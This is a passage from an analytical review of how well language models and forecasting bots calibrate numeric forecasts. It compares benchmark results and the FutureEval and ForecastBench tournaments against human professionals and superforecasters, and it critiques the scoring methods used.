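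Higher coverage can come with a worse interval score. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, asked several small models for the order of magnitude of quantities such as the number of pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania. GPT-4o-mini's ranges covered about the same share of answers whether it was asked for 90% confidence (63%) or 99% (64%). The researchers then built ranges from the probabilities the model assigned to each possible answer. At the 90% level, this raised coverage to 85% but worsened the interval score from 27.9 to 33.3, because the penalty for wider ranges outweighed the benefit of fewer misses. Conformal adjustment improved both coverage and score.

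*QuantSightBench* applies the interval score to logarithms, so that questions with answers in the billions don't outweigh those with answers in percentages. Opus 4.6 scored 7.00 and GPT-5.4 scored 7.32 (lower is better). Both scores are poor because, assuming natural logarithms, a forecaster whose ranges always contained the answer would score 7 if the top of each range were about 1,100 times the bottom.

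A small number of huge misses could explain this. A model that wrote "3" instead of 3,000,000 would be off by a factor of a million, which adds about 276 points to the score on that question. Twenty such mistakes in 1,000 questions would add 5.5 to the average. If confusion over units is common, it would also help explain the low coverage of very large quantities, and a user could catch many of these errors by eye.

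The benchmark's evidence that models widen their ranges on harder questions is weaker than it looks. The benchmark divides both the width of each range and the error by the true value, and finds that the two rise together. They would do so even if a model always gave a range of 20% either side of its guess. If the model guesses 1,000 and the truth is 1,000, the width is 0.4 times the truth and the error is zero. If the truth is instead 100, the same range is 4 times the truth and the error is 9 times the truth.

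### Newer models and economic experiments

Newer models are the main exception to the pattern of overconfidence. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the registered plans of economic studies, nearly all of them randomised trials, and asked for quantiles of the effects the studies would report. The 1,459 questions came from 36 papers, all first released in 2026. Vivalt tested each model only on papers released after that model's reported training cutoff, and the models had no web access.

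For five models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, the 80% ranges covered between 74.7% and 82.9% of the reported effects. GPT-5.1's ranges covered 65.3%, and it was the only model whose coverage differed clearly from 80%. Wider ranges generally went with larger errors. Here Vivalt measured widths and errors in standard deviations of the outcome, without dividing by the true effect, so this result doesn't have the problem described above.

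Choosing the top tenth of effects by their 90% quantile instead of their mean would replace 21% to 40% of the choices, depending on the model.

It may be unusually easy to give ranges for such studies, because a registered plan often includes the planned sample size. A model can use this to estimate how much the result will vary by chance, and the prompt told the models to allow for that variation. News questions rarely include similar information. The evidence is also weaker than the number of questions suggests, because forecast errors on questions from the same paper are related, and GPT-6 Astra's results come from only 21 papers.

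Differences between models don't fully explain the better coverage. Opus 4.6 was among Vivalt's five well-calibrated models, yet its 90% ranges covered only 73.6% of answers in *QuantSightBench*. GPT-5.1 was one of the better models on the news questions and the worst on the economic ones.

Other 2026 results are much less encouraging. In *Predictive Credit* (2026), 80% ranges for the results of machine-learning experiments covered only 46–54% of outcomes. Giving the model the fullest context widened its ranges by about 21% without raising coverage. In *CausalDS* (2026), where models estimate causal effects from simulated data, GPT-6 Astra's 95% ranges covered 46% of the true values. A model that gives good ranges in one field may therefore give poor ones in another.

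### Distributions for statistics drawn from datasets

OpenEstimate, a benchmark by Renda and colleagues, scores whole distributions instead of single ranges. Its 178 quantities are mostly averages for narrow groups in three real datasets, such as the average weight of American adults who have diabetes and a blood mercury level within a given range. The researchers randomly chose the conditions that define the groups, so the answers are unlikely to appear in the model's training text. The model picks a normal, lognormal or beta distribution and gives parameters that describe its uncertainty about the average, not the variation between people.

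Renda and colleagues compared each distribution with a baseline calculated from five records drawn at random from the relevant group. The table gives the model's CRPS divided by this baseline's, so a value above 1 means the model did worse than the baseline.

| Model | Company finance | Health | Salaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 1.01 | 1.17 | 2.42 |
| o3-mini | 0.99 | 1.35 | 3.17 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.04 | 1.65 | 2.50 |
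| GPT-4o | 1.10 | 1.86 | 3.31 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.13 | 2.76 | 4.56 |

The ratios can be converted to sample sizes if we assume that the baseline's CRPS shrinks with the square root of the number of records, as the error of an average does. On that assumption, o4-mini's distributions scored as well as baselines built from about five companies, between three and four people in the health survey, and slightly less than one job advertisement.

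Combining o4-mini's weak distribution with five records still gave a more accurate estimate than the records alone about 70% of the time in each of the three datasets.

Renda and colleagues asked GPT-4o and o4-mini for parameters, for five quantiles, and for a mean and standard deviation, and found that the choice had no consequential effect. Changing o4-mini's reasoning effort also made little difference. These models are now old, and the quantities are facts about existing data, so the results may not apply to current models' forecasts.

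### Comparisons with time-series models

A user who wants a distribution for a price could use a time-series model, trained on numerical histories and designed to produce quantiles, instead of a language model. Few studies compare the distributions that the two kinds of model report. *WhatIf-Bench* (2026), for example, asks language models only for medians because requests for many quantiles caused persistent formatting errors.

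Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation*, compared distributions by running every model ten times and treating the ten answers as samples. Their 190 series cover Google searches, commodity prices and exchange rates, and the forecasts extend 12 days or weeks ahead. The language models also received text about holidays, related series and recent events, which the time-series models couldn't use. Point error here is relative to a simple seasonal forecast.

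| Model | Type | CRPS | Point error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Language | 0.258 | 0.643 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Language | 0.276 | 0.650 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Language | 0.277 | 0.708 |
| Sundial | Time-series | 0.278 | 0.771 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | Time-series | 0.293 | 0.645 |
| Moirai-2.0 | Time-series | 0.327 | 0.722 |

All three language models had a better CRPS, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the text. But the scoring method probably put two of the time-series models, TimesFM and Moirai, at a disadvantage. They normally give the same output for the same input. Ten identical answers have no spread, so their CRPS is just their absolute error.

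The figures fit this explanation. Moirai's CRPS and point error are both 1.12 times TimesFM's. Sundial, which draws random samples by design, has the worst point error of the six models but the best CRPS of the three time-series models. The comparison therefore seems to favor models that have any spread at all. A fair test would score the quantiles that TimesFM and Moirai produce directly.

Those quantiles could be quite good, judging by another time-series model. In *$t_0$* (2026), the model's 80% ranges covered 78.4% of outcomes and its 50% ranges covered 47.8%. None of the language models in *QuantSightBench* came as close to its target coverage, though this isn't a direct comparison because the series differ from those in the language-model benchmarks.

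### The direction of the errors

A range can miss because it is too narrow or because its centre is in the wrong place, and coverage alone doesn't distinguish the two. In *CausalDS*, 72% of the ranges that missed were well centred but too narrow, and 27% were badly centred. *QuantSightBench* doesn't report how many answers fell above the ranges and how many fell below.

The direction of the error varies across the studies that report it. The models in OpenEstimate tended to guess too high, with the true value in the lowest quarter of the stated distribution more than a quarter of the time. In the measles data of Lee and colleagues, all 28 models set their 75% quantiles too low at 20 weeks. Merrill and colleagues found that more capable models set their upper quantiles much too high on growth series that later broke.

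The higher coverage of newer models in *QuantSightBench* is compatible with the results on growth series. A higher upper quantile can only increase coverage, and a logarithmic score penalizes overshooting only slightly. Raising the top of a range from 4,000 to 20,000 adds 16,000 to an ordinary interval score but only 1.6 to the logarithmic one. A benchmark that uses coverage and a logarithmic score could therefore miss the fault that Merrill and colleagues found using the CRPS.

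These benchmarks measure how miscalibrated finished models are, but they can't show that accuracy training caused the miscalibration. People also tend to give ranges that are too narrow, so a model could have learned to do the same from human writing before any post-training.

Comparisons between models from the same developer don't settle the question either. In OpenEstimate, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, which had extra reinforcement learning for reasoning, had a better CRPS than GPT-4o on all three datasets. DeepSeek built DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 from the same base model, and trained R1 largely by rewarding correct answers. Liu and colleagues found that R1 had a worse point error than V3 (0.78 against 0.72), but they don't report R1's CRPS.

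## Tournaments that score AI and human forecasters

If a model's 90% ranges contain only 75% of outcomes, the model may be a poor forecaster, or the questions may have been hard for anyone. Tournaments can help distinguish these explanations because skilled people forecast the same kinds of questions. The two main series are FutureEval, from the forecasting site Metaculus, and ForecastBench, from the Forecasting Research Institute, the group behind the simulated games described earlier. FutureEval collects distributions as well as yes/no probabilities, while ForecastBench has so far included only yes/no questions.

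### How FutureEval works

Metaculus' *FutureEval* has three parts: a ranking of models that are all given the same prompt, tournaments in which developers enter their own bots, and human baselines. A bot is a program that receives a question, usually searches for news, calls one or more language models and submits a forecast. In the Spring 2026 tournament, 173 bots competed on 297 scored questions. About 56% of the questions were yes/no, 31% numeric and 13% multiple-choice. One numeric question asked for the average price of gasoline in the United States in April 2026.

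Ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus calls Pros, answered 99 of the same questions. They had three days for each question and could read and discuss each other's forecasts. The bots forecast during the last 90 minutes of that period and couldn't see the Pros' forecasts.

Metaculus ranks the bots on the questions that the Pros did not answer and puts the top ten in a team, so a bot can't earn its place through luck on the questions used to score the team. For yes/no questions, a team's forecast is the median of its members' probabilities. For multiple-choice questions, it is the median for each option, rescaled to total 100%. For numeric questions, it is the average of the members' distributions.

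Averaging the bots' forecasts can hide overconfidence. Suppose one bot expects a gasoline price of \$3.90 and another expects \$4.10, each with a standard deviation of 5 cents. The average of their two distributions has a standard deviation of 11 cents. A team can therefore be well calibrated even if every member's distribution is too narrow. The Pros' team benefits in the same way, but someone who asks a single model for a forecast does not.

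### From two forecasts to one score

The head-to-head score compares the probabilities that the teams gave to what happened:

$$100\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{bots}}}{p_{\text{Pros}}}.$$

A score of zero is a tie, and a positive score means the bots did better. If the bots give an event 40%, the Pros give it 50%, and it happens, the bots score −22. For a continuous quantity, the score uses each team's probability density at the outcome, which is the height of the team's curve at that point.

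The gasoline price turned out to be \$4.103. In an invented example, both teams submit bell curves centred on \$4.00, with a standard deviation of 10 cents for the Pros and 20 cents for the bots. At \$4.103, the Pros' curve has a height of 2.35 and the bots' curve has a height of 1.75, so the bots would score −30. If the price had been \$4.30, the heights would have been 0.044 and 0.65, and the bots would have scored +268.

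If the true standard deviation of prices is 10 cents, the wider forecast loses 83% of the time and averages −32, so the extra width lowers scores in the long run. But over 21 questions, a single unexpected price like \$4.30 would add almost 13 points to the bots' average.

### Scores by question type

In the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus found the Pros well ahead of the AI forecasters on every type of question. A year later the gaps were much smaller.

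| Question type | Q2 2025 score | Questions | Spring 2026 score | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | −14.8 | 55 | −2.51 | 63 |
| Numeric (continuous in 2026) | −23.2 | 21 | +3.47 | 21 |
| Multiple-choice | −32.9 | 17 | −5.02 | 9 |
| All | −20.03 | 93 | −1.25 | 99 |

The Spring total includes six more numeric questions, apparently those with only a few possible values. Judging by the totals, the bots averaged about +1 on these six, which would leave a lead of about 3 points across all 27 numeric questions.

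Metaculus advises readers not to put much weight on these breakdowns. It reports no confidence intervals for the numeric scores because they failed a normality test. The overall Spring result gives a rough idea of the uncertainty. Its 95% interval of −4.87 to 2.37 implies a standard deviation of about 18 points across questions. If numeric scores varied by the same amount, the interval for 21 of them would run from about −5 to +12. The true interval is probably wider, since one surprising number can produce a very large score. The Spring figures are therefore not enough to establish that the bots gave better distributions than the Pros, or even that they did better on numbers than on yes/no questions.

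The evidence for improvement since 2025 is stronger. The numeric score rose by 27 points, about 2.7 standard errors by the same rough method. Multiple-choice scores rose by 28 points and yes/no scores by 12. The change in the mix of questions explains little of the overall improvement, because the 2025 scores with the Spring mix would have given an overall result of about −18.7 instead of −20.0.

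The numeric gap closed faster than the yes/no gap. If newer models had been getting better at yes/no forecasts and worse at distributions, we would expect the numeric gap to have widened or closed more slowly. However, the difference between the two improvements is only about 1.2 standard errors, and the yes/no gap was smaller to begin with. Developers also improved their bots' software during the year, so the newer models may not explain all of the improvement.

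Earlier tournaments give some evidence in the other direction. The two 2024 tournaments had only yes/no questions, and the bot team scored −11.3 and −8.9. When Metaculus added the other question types in 2025, the bots' scores fell to −17.7 and then −20.03. Metaculus suggested that the new types and the Pros' growing experience as a team both contributed. The new types can't explain the whole fall, because the bots' score on yes/no questions alone also fell, to −14.8 in the second quarter of 2025. All of these averages are uncertain by about ten points either way.

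*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bot team scored −0.26 overall in the next tournament. If the teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would be very common by chance (p = 0.935). The p-value implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so either team could really have been about six points better. The change since Spring was also well within chance (p = 0.784). The near-tie doesn't show whether the lead on numeric questions lasted, because an overall score can combine a lead on one type of question with a deficit on another, as it did in Spring.

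The near-tie was also with a selected team of bots rather than a typical bot. A team of all 274 Summer bots scored −12.08. When Wilson ranked Pros and bots as individuals, Pros took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in Spring.

In Spring, the Pros scored better on 64% of the questions, but the averages were close because many of the bots' wins were larger. Wider, more cautious forecasts would produce this pattern, as in the gasoline example, and so would occasional news that the bots found and the Pros missed. The 64% figure covers all question types, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

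### What else affects the numeric scores

Metaculus sets a lower and an upper bound for each numeric question and rejects any forecast that puts almost no probability between them. Its website also stops people from entering such forecasts. The rule prevents enormous negative scores, but it also spares bots the penalty for their worst errors. If the bounds allowed only thousands of measles cases, Metaculus would never score a forecast that put nearly all its probability on millions. By contrast, averages like those of Merrill and colleagues depended heavily on a few absurd forecasts. Metaculus says that rejections happened occasionally, mostly with weaker models, so they probably did little to help the ten best bots. Even with the rule, the bots lost badly on numeric questions in 2025.

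Some bot developers gained points on questions whose answers can only be whole numbers. Suppose a forecaster gives a 4% chance to Airbus delivering exactly 60 aircraft in a month. On a continuous question, a person's smooth curve spreads that 4% from 59.5 to 60.5. A bot can put it all in the quarter-unit around 60, which makes its curve four times as high there. If Airbus delivers 60 aircraft, the bot scores 139 points more than a person who gave the same probabilities. Metaculus calls this a "porcupine distribution" because of its many spikes.

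If one bot in a team of ten did this and the other nine submitted the smooth curve, the team would gain 26 points on that question, enough to raise its average over 21 questions by 1.2 points. Metaculus removes the advantage by converting such questions to a list of separate values when it discovers the problem. Any questions it missed would have biased the numeric score in the bots' favor.

Bots also build their distributions with prewritten code. The winner in Spring, GreeneiBot2, assembles its numeric forecasts from percentiles and spikes, checks them against the site's rules and combines several runs. Another bot, nostreambot, joins the model's quantiles with a smooth curve. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus' own analyses and outside research, reports that several prize-winners in the site's Fall 2025 bot tournament found the numeric code in its template inadequate. One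 had more success asking the model for a mean and standard deviation than for percentiles.

Software errors can also lower a bot's score. A units error lost nostreambot 80 points on a single question. In the second quarter of 2025, many bots shared code that misread multiple-choice answers, and Metaculus had to rerun eight questions. Developers also adjust probabilities after the model has given them, and 38% of the Fall 2025 winners capped their most extreme forecasts. These errors and adjustments make a bot's score a poor measure of the distribution its model would give on request.

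Another difficulty is that the logarithmic score depends only on the height of the forecast curve at the outcome. Suppose two forecasters spread 90% of their probability evenly from 0 to 1,000 cases. One spreads the remaining 10% from 1,000 to 2,000 and the other from 1,000 to 20,000. If the outcome is 500, they get the same logarithmic score. The CRPS would be 98 for the first and 158 for the second, because it also depends on how far the rest of the probability lies from the outcome.

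This matters for the inverse scaling that Merrill and colleagues found, which came mostly from upper quantiles that were much too high. That fault would have little effect on a head-to-head score whenever the outcome was ordinary, and the bounds on each question would also limit how high the quantiles could go. So a tie with the Pros is compatible with Merrill and colleagues' result. It is also compatible with overconfidence of the kind *QuantSightBench* found, since the Pros' ranges might be too narrow as well.

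### ForecastBench and the claim of parity

Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *ForecastBench*, introduced a benchmark that generates new questions automatically and updates them regularly. Half of the questions come from data series such as share prices and conflict counts. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Every answer is the probability of a yes. To make Brier scores easier to read, the institute now converts them to an index,

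$$100\,\big(1-\sqrt{\text{Brier}}\big),$$

on which always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100.

The human standard is the median forecast of a group of superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. The p-value for equal accuracy was 0.41 for the best system, from the company Cassi AI, and between 0.14 and 0.16 for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. The data therefore can't rule out equal accuracy, but they don't establish it either. The institute says the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

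Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions and was the first named AI system to do so. The institute considers these questions a better test of human-like skill because they often concern one-off events with no long data series to consult.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, had already objected to the benchmark in April. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that most questions from its clients involve several options or a continuous quantity, for which they need a distribution and the reasons behind it. ForecastBench doesn't test this. The company has a commercial interest in that argument, but de Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, makes a similar one in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). He writes that decision-makers struggle to use the probability of one outcome on its own.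 He also compares the bots' recent tournament successes to exhibition results rather than strict head-to-head contests.

Good Judgment's other main objection in *Not So Fast*, its reply to the parity claim, is to the human baseline. The superforecasters answered one set of questions in July 2024, and AI systems have answered different questions since. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and had little chance to update their forecasts, whereas research on superforecasting has found that teams do better.

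The institute acknowledges that its comparison becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment replies that another round with the same design would become less reliable in the same way. FutureEval partly addresses this objection, because its Pros work as a team and answer the same questions as the bots at about the same time. Good Judgment cited the Pros' large leads there as evidence in favor of human forecasters, but the Spring and Summer 2026 tournaments were nearly tied. Good Judgment's other complaint about FutureEval, that all the questions are short-term, still holds.

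These results don't show how well skill on yes/no questions carries over to other kinds. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, and that researchers need to learn how performance declines as questions become less traditional. His main example is the conditional forecast, such as the chance of a stock market crash if a given party wins an election. When the institute tested conditional forecasts about a year earlier, the AI systems of the time did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. AI systems might also do worse when asked for a distribution.

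### Scores against the market price

ForecastBench shows entrants the current market price for each market question, so an entrant can score well by repeating it. The institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had largely done this. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompt, and 26 of 122 matched them exactly. Good Judgment complains that the parity announcement didn't say whether the leading systems do the same.

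*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 entries with the market, using 423,396 forecasts on settled questions. After correction for the number of tests, 442 entries were significantly less accurate than the market and none was significantly more accurate.

The benchmark scores entries against the price on the day forecasts were due, whereas Dominus describes the 442 as losing to the price they were shown. The price in the prompt was ten days older and less accurate, with a Brier score of 0.084 compared with 0.077. Using the older price makes the result a little less severe but doesn't overturn it. On the published leaderboard, 204 of 273 entries did no better than someone who copied the older price, and 239 did no better than someone who copied the newer one.

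The two forecasters at the centre of the dispute both had better Brier scores than the market, Cassi by 0.022 (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters by 0.017 (p = 0.017). Neither difference is statistically significant after correcting for 527 tests, but the institute and Good Judgment had singled out these two before Dominus ran the analysis, so it is reasonable to judge them without that correction. The claim that no entrant beats the market is therefore too strong for these two.

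Good forecasters and good markets will often agree, so a forecast close to the market price doesn't prove that the forecaster copied it. The clearest evidence that the price matters comes from the institute's simple baseline models, which answered the same questions with and without the price.

| Forecast on market questions | Index |
|---|---|
| Baseline models without the price (median) | 51.5 |
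| Baseline models with the price (median) | 68.1 |
| The price in the prompt, unchanged | 70.9 |

These models did little better than answering 50% every time when they weren't given the market price. When they were given it, they still did worse than if they had copied it. They had no access to news, so the table doesn't show how well the leading entrants, which search for evidence, forecast. The superforecasters saw market prices too, and some mentioned them in their reasoning.

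In its original paper, the institute had disclosed the effect of showing models the prices, and it publishes a separate leaderboard that excludes the models that saw them. It told Dominus that the price on the due date is the right standard for tournament entrants because they have tools and supporting software. That is a fair answer for yes/no questions, since a system that can look up the latest price should have to improve on it to get credit for skill.

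Entrants would gain less from copying markets when they forecast distributions, because markets seldom cover enough thresholds of one quantity to supply its quantiles. The institute planned to add quantile questions in autumn 2026. These would also test the kind of forecast that Good Judgment's clients ask for.

### What is known about the entrants' training

Most entrants do not disclose how they trained their models, which limits what tournament results can show about training. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench* says that entries need not be open source. Torchcast, whose three entries led the preliminary ForecastBench ranking in July, told the institute that it combines commercial models with some it trained itself.

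The ten highest-placed outside developers who answered FutureEval's Spring survey all used GPT-5.2 or a later GPT-5 model for their bots' final predictions. OpenAI hasn't disclosed enough about how it trained these models to tell how much of the training rewarded correct answers, or whether any of it scored full distributions. The bots' results therefore can't show whether rewarding correct answers helped or harmed their forecasts.

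Results from the few entrants with known forecast training don't answer the question either. Mantic, the company that trained GPT-OSS-120B on yes/no questions about dates, had a bot in the top-ten team in both 2025 and Spring 2026, but Metaculus notes that the bot's results may not have come from the trained model. Foresight-32B, which Lightning Rod Labs trained with the *Future-as-Label* method, ranked first on a live sports leaderboard. That is consistent with the earlier results on yes/no training, but it doesn't test the model's quantiles.

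The tournaments are evidence against the broad claim that language models trained in current ways can't produce useful distributions. In Spring 2026, a team of bots built largely on such models didn't clearly lose to the Pros on numeric questions, though it had a year earlier. If the claim were true, the team should have clearly lost again. This evidence is limited to 27 numeric questions and to models with carefully built software around them, so it doesn't show that a user would get equally good quantiles from a chatbot.

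Metaculus's own bots allow a cleaner comparison. It ran 65 of them in Spring, all with the same prompt but with different models or search services. Eight pairs differed only in how much the model reasoned, and in each pair the bot that reasoned more had the higher average score. GPT-5.1, for example, averaged 11.3 points with high reasoning effort and 4.6 without. Over two fifths of the questions were numeric or multiple-choice, so longer reasoning probably did not badly damage the distributions these bots submitted. The averages could still hide some damage on those questions. The comparison also tests reasoning rather than training, because both bots in each pair used the same trained model.

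A breakdown of these bots' scores by question type would be more informative than the comparison with the Pros, because the bots answered about 90 scored numeric questions instead of 27. It would show whether, with the same prompt and software, the models with the best yes/no scores also gave the best distributions. To test the effect of training, Metaculus could enter the differently trained copies of one model needed for the direct test described earlier. Because the questions are live, none of the copies could have seen the answers.
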